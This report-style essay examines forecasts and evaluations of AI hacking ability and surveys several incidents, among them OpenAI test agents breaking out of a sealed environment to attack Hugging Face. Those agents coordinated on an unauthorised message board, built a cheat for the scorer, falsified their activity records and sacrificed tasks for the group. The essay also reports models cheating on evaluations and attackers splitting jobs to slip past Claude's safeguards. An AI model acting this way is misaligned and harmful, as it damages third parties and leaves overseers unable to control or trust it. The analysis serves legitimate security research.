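OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken in to steal the test's solutions. After six days at the company, three outside researchers reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), they needed only four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task.

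Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. They kept going because they had read about the benchmark online and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

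### Whether the break-in refutes the NCSC

The break-in was fully automated, since no human directed it. It was also end-to-end, running from a sealed test environment to another company's production servers. It was advanced in the ordinary sense of the word, because the agents found and combined at least three previously unknown flaws.

The NCSC could answer that it was assessing what states and criminals would do. No state or criminal chose this target. OpenAI supplied the models, computing power and hacking tasks, and removed the safeguards. Attacks that people have launched deliberately fit the NCSC's description less well than this one does. The JADEPUFFER ransomware attack relied on a flaw that was already public. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work for a Chinese state-sponsored group, and people did the rest.

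That answer applies to only half of the NCSC's judgement. The NCSC also said that skilled attackers would need to stay involved, and the break-in showed that they don't. OpenAI's technical report likewise advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. Criminals could still refute the other half by running such an attack before the forecast period ends, which is in a few weeks if "to 2027" excludes 2027 and a year later if it includes it. They may not have to wait long for a suitable model. The AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model it had tested by June 2026 was four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

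Even a complete miss would not show that the NCSC's analysts had judged badly, because things with a 30 percent chance happen about three times in ten. A hospital that read "unlikely" as "not before 2027" and planned accordingly made a bigger mistake than the NCSC did. The same analysts were almost certain that AI would further shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, which was then a matter of days. By one measure, it is now hours.

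### Who could have seen it coming

The day after OpenAI's admission, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the details would have been hard to predict but the hacking ability should have surprised nobody. Several independent benchmarks had already shown that the best models could find flaws in real software and build exploits for them. For example, Irregular had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered zero-days in widely used programs and mobile devices while attempting Irregular's tests. Hugging Face also wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting.

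Epoch AI's argument has the benefit of hindsight, but the test results it relies on predate its article. Most of those results came from models only a few months old. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend. Someone who followed the tests in June 2026 could therefore have expected an attack like this one, but a forecast made a year earlier by extending the trend would have put it later.

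Chris Meserole disagrees about the trend. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In June 2026, a month before the break-in, he told a US congressional subcommittee that the latest models' hacking skills "do not represent an unexpected jump in capability". The written version, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), gives two pieces of evidence for this.

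One forecast from early 2025 was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 87 percent a year later. The leading models of early 2026 scored about 80 percent, and Mythos then scored 93. Meserole considers this only slightly above the projection. But SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair ordinary programs, not whether it can break into them. Scores also cannot exceed 100 percent, so a rise from 80 to 93 looks small on a chart even though it eliminates about two-thirds of the remaining failures.

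The other is a series of discoveries in real software. An AI system found a flaw in the SQLite database in the summer of 2024. University researchers found 15 zero-days with AI in the spring of 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that August. The counts rose, and anyone who followed them should have expected more. They don't establish a rate, though, because the teams searched different programs with different amounts of effort. Even if they did, the thousands of zero-days that Mythos had found by April 2026 would be hard to fit to the same trend.

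Meserole is right that AI hacking had been improving visibly for two years, but the evidence favours Epoch AI's view that the 2026 models improved faster than before. AISI's tests measure hacking directly, and the institute counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it has seen. Meserole's member companies also have some interest in the view that this progress was unsurprising, since it supports the testimony's advice to strengthen existing channels between companies and governments instead of building new institutions. But the testimony also described the threat as real and said policymakers had been paying too little attention, so it was hardly an attempt to play down the danger.

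The agents' choices surprised people more than their abilities did. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, had come third in the AI Digest forecasting survey, but *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things Cotra still got wrong after reading OpenAI's first account. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face together, and one message board held more than 70,000 messages and files. Cotra had assumed that a few agents escaped separately and that reports of notes between them might be garbled. Some agents also sacrificed their own tasks to help the group, and some tried to falsify the records of what they had done.

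There had also been hints of such behaviour. AISI had described a model that was accidentally given an impossible task and tried to get into the system that ran the test. ExploitGym contained 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had the clearest warnings, in the May notes and the June alert, and accepts that some could have prompted an earlier response. Outsiders had much less information. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI did not describe another model's escape from a test environment until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

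### The same question in biology

Forecasts about AI and biological weapons are a useful comparison because researchers have asked both how well models would do on tests and how much they would help people in practice. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The researchers asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants predicted this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, before the study was published.

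Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match the virologists. The experts treated this ability as a future development, but AI already had it, so by their own estimates the risk had already risen fivefold.

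In the next study, forecasters made the opposite error and overestimated how much AI would help. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models. Before the results came in, forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 percent (about five people) and 5.2 percent (about four). Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off.

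People had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices. A novice with a chatbot still has to keep cells alive, and good advice may not be enough. The same caution applies to inexperienced criminals who ask a chatbot how to hack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda considered them only a moderate risk. The caution applies less to an AI agent that does the hacking itself, because it doesn't need a person to carry out the attack and can run its exploit on a real server just as it does in a test.

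### The infrastructure attack that did not come

In December 2025 RAND asked users of its forecasting site whether, before 1 July 2026, an AI-enabled attack by a state would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in any of the G20's 19 member countries. The crowd's final forecast was 4 percent, and no such attack occurred. Under the rules in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), phishing emails written by a model could have been enough to meet the AI requirement. The attack also had to be attributed to a state and cause real disruption, such as a two-hour service outage, which were harder conditions to meet.

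This result counts against the expectation that better models would bring down power grids within months, but it is weak evidence that the crowd had great foresight. The 4 percent is the last forecast before the question closed, when nearly all of the time had passed and participants could see that nothing had happened. A single quiet period also isn't enough to tell a good forecast from a mediocre one, because someone who had put the chance at 30 percent would have expected a quiet period too.

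The break-in at Hugging Face happened less than two weeks after the deadline. It would not have changed the answer even if it had happened earlier, because no state was behind it.

### Whether the errors run in one direction

The table sets these forecasts beside their results, along with two others from the AI Digest survey that had nothing to do with tests.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Result | Error |
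|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hacking** | | | | |
| Advanced uses of AI in attacks before 2025 | January 2024 | Unlikely | None publicly known | None |
| Cybench score, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OpenAI raises its rating of hacking risk to "medium" in 2025 | Around January 2025 | 60% chance | It did | None |
| Fully automated advanced attacks "to 2027" | May 2025 | Unlikely | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Too low |
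| Length of hacking tasks, if the trend continued | November 2025 | Doubles every 8 months | Grew much faster | Too low |
| State attack with AI disrupts G20 infrastructure by July 2026 | December 2025 to June 2026 | 4% chance | None | None |
| **Other subjects** | | | | |
| RE-Bench score, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
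| OSWorld score, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| SWE-Bench Verified score, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| SWE-Bench Verified score, early 2026 | Early 2025 | 87% | About 80% | Too high |
| AI matches the best virologists on a test | Before April 2025 | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Too low |
| Novices with AI complete laboratory tasks | 2025 | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |
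| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | Around January 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

Outside hacking, three forecasts were too low and four too high, so people do not seem to underestimate everything about AI. All three wrong forecasts about hacking were too low. This may mean that people underestimate AI's hacking ability, but if errors were equally likely in either direction, three out of three would be too low one time in eight. The three errors are also not fully independent, because the same leap in ability in 2026 broke the doubling trend and made the NCSC's judgement wrong.

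The choice of forecasts also favours underestimates. People still discuss the NCSC's judgement and the virology forecast because AI advanced faster than they predicted, while few revisit old warnings of an AI catastrophe that never happened. The AI Digest and RAND provide a fairer sample, since both set their questions in advance and published the answers regardless of the outcome. On hacking, that sample contains one clear underestimate, one change that forecasters thought more likely than not, and one attack that they rightly doubted.

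The forecasters were enthusiasts who expected rapid progress, yet their Cybench forecasts were 20 points too low. People who pay less attention to AI would probably have guessed even lower, though no comparable survey of security practitioners exists to confirm this. Meserole's remark that policymakers knew little about the trend is consistent with this, but it comes from one person's experience.

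Forecasters probably underestimated how soon the best models would master hacking tasks, but there is no evidence here that they underestimated the damage from attacks. A hospital could reasonably fix its security flaws sooner without assuming that its losses from attacks will grow as fast as the models' scores.

Some forecasts that are still open will test this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025 and had grown by about 27 percent a year since 2022. At that rate they would reach about $27 billion in 2026 without any added effect from AI, so only a figure well above that would suggest a change in the trend.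 Cotra has made the bolder prediction that the best AI agents will probably be able to set up their own hidden operation inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027.

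## What tests of hacking ability miss

Several of those forecasts were of test scores, which depend on how testers run the test. If they stop a model before it has finished, the score understates what the model can do. Leaving the target unguarded makes the score overstate what the model could do to a hospital with a security team, and some tests have both faults.

### Two dollars' worth of tokens

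AISI estimates time horizons from a set of self-contained tasks, each of which tests a skill such as breaking into a website. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time a task takes an expert. A simple curve of this kind is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here t is the expert's time in hours, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the model's results. AISI's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80 percent, where a − b ln t = ln 4. Suppose a model solves 95 percent of one-hour tasks and half of eight-hour tasks. Then a is about 2.9, b is about 1.4, and the horizon is about three hours.

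The calculation works only if the model fails often enough on the longer tasks. If it solves nearly everything up to AISI's 12-hour limit, its success rate never falls to 80 percent within that range, and the results fit a horizon of 13 hours as well as one of 130 hours.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple agent setup, with little software around the model. It accepts that both choices understate what models can do. But with these limits models still fail sometimes, which AISI needs to calculate a horizon, and the fixed budget lets it compare new models with old ones. By May 2026, models barely failed often enough even with the limits. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with the token cap, and all six every time without it.

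The cap is useful for measuring change, but it is very low by an attacker's standards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2, and a criminal hoping for a $200,000 ransom would be willing to spend more than that.

In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the estimated time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the institute raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since no task in the set takes that long.

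A token cap affects the longest tasks most, because the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time an expert needs. The 32 steps of The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model has finished them with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per hour of expert work, and at that rate the standard cap would cover less than two hours of it. The rate varies a lot between tasks, and Mythos Preview solved all the longest tasks within the cap. But when a model fails at a long task, it may just have run out of tokens.

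Repeating a short attempt does not substitute for running a longer one. If an attack needs 30 million tokens in a single run, twelve attempts of 2.5 million tokens each will all fail, even though they use 30 million in total.

Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the previous year, AISI found that the horizon grew about 60 percent faster with the larger budget. A test with a fixed token cap can therefore underestimate how fast models are improving, as well as how capable they are.

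More tokens don't help with every task. On a set of health-care questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concludes from the same pattern that a plain score is enough if extra spending hardly changes it, but that the measure has to take spending into account if the score keeps rising.

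*Elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, includes better tools and more expert help as well as more tokens. Differences in elicitation may explain why two assessments of GPT-6 Astra seem to disagree. Irregular found that the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Alternatively, the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened".

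### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In the spring of 2026, AISI had two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. A model with a 45 percent chance of success on each run would succeed three or fewer times in ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more times about as often. The Cooling Tower result is harder to explain by luck. Anyone who relied on the first test would have thought that Mythos Preview could not complete that attack, but the newer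 checkpoint soon did.

Both ranges soon became too easy, so AISI built harder ones in consultation with the NCSC. AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, the hardest of these. Within months, another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9 reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A still better model could not score any higher on this range, although it might finish sooner or more cheaply.

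The new ranges can still measure other models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three ranges with stronger security than the original two ranges, and neither model finished the hardest one.

### RAND's tests of people and agents

AISI also commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. They attempted three chains of hacking tasks, which involved moving through networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half could use leading AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

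Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The effects on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, but AI may still have made a difference. If half of the participants were novices, each group had only about 39 of them, too few to reliably tell an 18-point gain from chance.

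Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in a chain. The researchers think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, more than a steady advantage. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this difference wasn't significant either. The models' safeguards also hindered the people with AI. Half of them had a request refused, and 40 percent of those needed at least three follow-ups.

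In a second study, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

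One model also built on progress that another model had made on the same system. This saved time and money, so its result was probably a little better than it would have been on a fresh copy. But a criminal's agent could do the same on a system that its owner had not fully repaired after an earlier attack.

Three things changed between the two studies:

| | People with chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
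| Model | Leading models of August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Tools | The model gives advice in a chat | The model runs commands and reads the results |
| Human role | Carries out the attack | Restarts stuck processes |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agents solved all of them |

Some of the improvement probably came from the model itself. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested two generations of Claude as single agents with the same software on a practice network of 15 machines. The best Opus 4.5 run captured 8 of 27 flags, and the best Opus 4.6 run captured 14. The comparison is rough because technical faults ended most of the Opus 4.5 runs early.

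A chatbot may suggest a command with a mistake in it, and it gets no error message unless the user reports one. An agent with tools can run the command, get the error immediately, and correct the mistake. Tools can therefore turn the same knowledge into a working attack.

A novice who follows an AI's advice has to understand it, type it correctly and keep going for hours. Someone who starts an AI agent doesn't have to do any of this. A skilled person might still help the agent, but Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* that evaluations have mostly tested AI on its own.

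RAND's results cannot show how much each change contributed. Researchers could isolate the effect of the newer models by running the 2025 models inside Claude Code on the same challenges. They could also give one group of novices Opus 4.6 as an ordinary chatbot and another group Claude Code. If tools turned out to matter most, older open-weight models would become more dangerous whenever somebody built better software around them.

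The combined result is more urgent for the hospital, because a person who could not have attacked its old booking program in 2025, even with a chatbot, may now be able to start an agent that can. But the RAND challenges were passive systems with flaws to find, and nobody was trying to stop the agents.

### Targets that do not fight back

AISI's original ranges made the attacker's job easier. A model started inside the network, so it did not have to get past the hospital's email filter or steal a login. There were no defenders or defensive tools, and a model was not penalized for setting off an alarm.

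Suppose each action an intruder takes has an independent 2 percent chance of alerting the monitoring team. After 100 actions, the chance that the team has been alerted is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A test without defenders would still count every attack that reached its goal as a success. The extra tokens a model needs to show its full ability may also let it take more actions, which would give defenders more chances to catch it.

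Some evidence suggests that avoiding detection is a separate skill. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on Irregular's short tasks in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent.

Testers also tend to choose tasks with clear answers. Tang and colleagues say capture-the-flag tasks are popular partly because they offer controlled conditions and objective success criteria. A flag signals to the model that there is something to find, but a real intruder may spend days on a program with no usable flaw. Irregular's FrontierCyber test is closer to real conditions because it uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, or 38 percent, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

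Even FrontierCyber makes some attacks easier than they would be in practice. In one challenge, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

A score can also be too high because the model did not do the work itself. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break the rules in some runs, for example by looking up solutions online. The rate ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand and knows of no case in which successful cheating raised a score. In one run on the 15-machine practice network, the agent appeared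 to capture 19 flags, but the researchers discovered that it had found published solutions, and they could verify only 14 of them.

A model may also have seen the answers during training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried about contamination. It built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two zero-days, so in this case the high score seems to have reflected real skill.

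Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards, which is right for measuring what the model can do but not for predicting what a customer can do with it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately ran one set of tests without the developers' filters and gave the agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have. In some of these runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that followed. A model might score lower under the new controls without being less capable, so results from before and after October 2026 may not be comparable.

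### Tests with active defenders

A few tests in 2026 did include defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two simulated networks for an hour at a time, first undefended and then against AI agents that could change settings and block connections:

| Defence | Flags captured on 6 machines | Flags captured on 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
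| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Protecting one machine did little, as weakest-link reasoning predicts. On the smaller network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker got in through a second server with the same flaw. A single defender with control of the whole network stopped the attack completely, at a cost of $1.31 to $6.41.

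These results make defence look easier than it is. The defenders had administrator passwords and full knowledge of the network, and many of the weaknesses, such as default passwords, were simple to fix. On the larger network, the successful defenders set the firewalls to block connections by default, which made every server unreachable. The researchers counted captured flags but did not measure whether ordinary users could still work, which a real defender, such as a hospital, would have to ensure.

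The team also used two more realistic networks and gave the defender a 30-minute head start. On a simulated company network, Opus 4.6 as defender slowed the attack to a third of its speed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45 percent. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times as fast but failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. Its faster detection therefore did not help, and it lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

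In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 more attacks with Opus 4.6. Ten were on a company network, and in all ten the attacker compromised between 2 and 12 machines despite the defender. In eight of those ten, it took over Velociraptor, the tool the defender used to control the machines, and issued its own commands through it.

All ten attacks on a military network failed or ended in stalemate, but the defenders may not be the only reason. In earlier tests, an unopposed AI attacker had needed about 48 hours to take over the military network and only 4 to take over a company network. The sessions with defenders lasted about six hours, including the defender's head start. The researchers argue that more time would have changed nothing because the attackers had begun to repeat themselves. A six-hour attack on the same network without a defender would have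 been a better comparison.

Both studies' teams include staff from Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller defending model, and from the company that supplied the realistic networks. The studies also used an attacker much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. In May 2026 AISI said it was adding active defences to its tests, but Zero Energy still had no security team when GPT-6.2 Astra solved it.

### What a test report has to state

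Success rates from different tests can look alike even when the tests have little in common:

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | Company network in *Synthetic APTs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Target | Weakly defended, with a planted way in | Stronger controls, no planted way in | Security software installed |
| Starting access | Already inside | More than intended | An entry point |
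| Active defender | None | None | An AI agent with a 30-minute head start |
| Budget | Up to 100 million tokens | $168 for the median run | About five and a half hours |
| Successful runs | 6 of 10 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 10 |

The tests defined success differently, so the last row doesn't show that an active defender makes no difference. On The Last Ones, a model had to complete all 32 steps. On the company network, the attacker succeeded if it gained control of the system that manages the network's accounts, or spread to at least three machines. A report therefore has to include each test's definition of success along with the results.

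Testers also have to report the exact version of the model, its tools, any human help, and the number of runs. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, they should state that it is a minimum. If the test included defenders, they should state what the defenders knew, how long they had to prepare, and whether the network remained usable. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the defence would work in a place such as a hospital.

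These details establish a capability, but judging the threat also requires knowing who could use it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to get around its hacking safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals protect the hospital only from people who have to go through OpenAI's service.

A hospital can already conclude from Zero Energy that network controls alone may not keep out an attacker with such a model and a few hundred dollars. But it needs a test with a similar monitoring team on duty to estimate how often its own team would stop the attack.

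## Whether greater hacking ability has led to more harm

Attacks on real organisations involve the security teams, customers and money that most of those tests leave out, but nobody controls the conditions of a real attack. An investigator examining a server often can't tell whether a person or an AI agent broke in, because both can use the same tools on the same flaw. Showing that AI has done harm therefore requires evidence of the damage and separate evidence of AI's role in it.

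The Hugging Face break-in is the best established case, because the company that ran the agents and the company they attacked both published findings from their own records. Other cases have much less evidence behind them. Genians Security Center, for example, judged that generative AI had written some financial documents that attackers used as bait. The documents read naturally and looked like real business papers, but a careful person could also have written them. The evidence for the most disputed cases is stronger than this but weaker than the evidence for the Hugging Face break-in.

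### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Some press coverage confused the two figures, including CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, which described the 30 targets as breaches.

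The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also built a program that split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours mapping a network, finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the systems behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit.

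Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People account for at most 14 percent of the time in Anthropic's examples, which is consistent with the estimate. But the estimate leaves out the work of building the program. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part.

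Suppose people spend 500 hours building such a program, and AI then does 900 of the 1,000 hours of work in the attacks. AI has done 90 percent of the work in the attacks but only 60 percent of the work in the whole project. If the group runs ten campaigns of that size with the same program, AI's share of the whole project rises to 86 percent. Once somebody has built a good program, each further attack needs little human labour.

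People still had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Klein estimated that without Claude, the campaign would have taken a team of about ten.

Critics objected that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that these are traces, such as the attackers' tools and server addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Anthropic did not answer a request for technical details. Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that had agreements with it.

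Published indicators would have helped other victims find out that the group had attacked them, but would not have shown how much of the work AI did, because a server address looks the same whether a person or an AI is using it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked for more relevant evidence, such as prompts, code samples, failures and the number of times people had to intervene.

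Anthropic supplied some of this detail seven months later. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Claude used a flaw in a public web server to send commands into a victim's cloud systems. It collected keys and passwords there, used them to reach other machines, and prepared tens of thousands of internal records for a final download that a person directed.

This makes the account more specific, but it also comes from Anthropic. The company had reasons to play the story down, since its own product had carried out the attacks, and to play it up, since the attacks showed what the product could do. The intrusions are credible, and Anthropic was in a good position to see what Claude did, but the 80 to 90 percent figure is the company's own estimate, based on records that outsiders cannot inspect. The report also does not put a value on the damage.

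### The South Korean bank attacks

Evidence of damage is much better for a series of attacks in South Korea from late September to early October 2026, because banks there reported their own losses. *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, counted at least nine banks that had disclosed attacks or that local media had named as targets. By 14 October, regulators had found 16 affected financial firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026).

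Much of the stolen data came from two firms, Yegaram Savings Bank, which reported about 40,000 affected people, and Shinhan Bank, which reported about 25,000. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89. The records included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. Some also included resident registration numbers, which South Koreans use to prove their identity. Regulators had found no sign that the attacker took account or card numbers, but they warned customers to expect phishing and loan scams. Any losses from those scams would come later and be hard to trace to this theft.

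Demand deposits at the five largest banks also fell 3 percent, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October, as Park (2026) reports in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*. Customers moved this money themselves, and none of it was stolen. Such deposits also rise and fall for ordinary reasons, so the attacks may explain only part of the drop.

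The evidence of AI's part comes mainly from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which the American security company CrowdStrike published on 7 October. ARTEX is a free program that uses a language model to test networks for weaknesses. A Chinese security engineer had put it on GitHub earlier in the year, with a notice not to use it against live systems.

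CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one internet address, which hosted a copy of ARTEX. On this server and another, the attacker had left publicly accessible folders containing instructions to the AI, settings and records of past sessions. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker used ARTEX mainly to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services. ARTEX ran mostly on a model from DeepSeek. The attacker also used Claude Code with the models GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, and asked Claude where to sell the stolen data.

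The open folders are better evidence than a polished document because they record what the attacker asked AI to do. They show less clearly how much of each break-in the agents carried out alone.

They contain even less information about who was behind it. In one session, the user asked for a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Maoming, a city in Guangdong, China. CrowdStrike thinks these details probably belong to the attacker. But Lee (2026) points out in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the user had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. A man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter.

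CrowdStrike was only moderately confident that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. Police had linked 28 internet addresses to the attacks, but most of these hid the attacker's real location. They had not ruled out an organised group, and their investigation was still growing on 9 October (Jhoo, 2026, *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*).

The known entry points fit the weakest-link argument. At one bank, the attacker got in through a service that let brokers check on loan applications, and at another through a system that supported employees' mobile work. Regulators reviewed 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130 of them, including missing patches, software that its makers no longer supported, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. An attacker who tried many firms with the same tool would have found plenty of openings, though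 the 16 affected firms were not necessarily all among the 130.

Anthropic's safeguards seem to have had limited effect. Slashdot's *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the attacker also used free Chinese models because Anthropic's tools generally refuse illegal requests. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told the Post that "The models are interchangeable." This is too strong as a general claim because models differ greatly on hard hacking tests, but a cheap model was apparently good enough to attack these banks.

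### The same tool in professional hands
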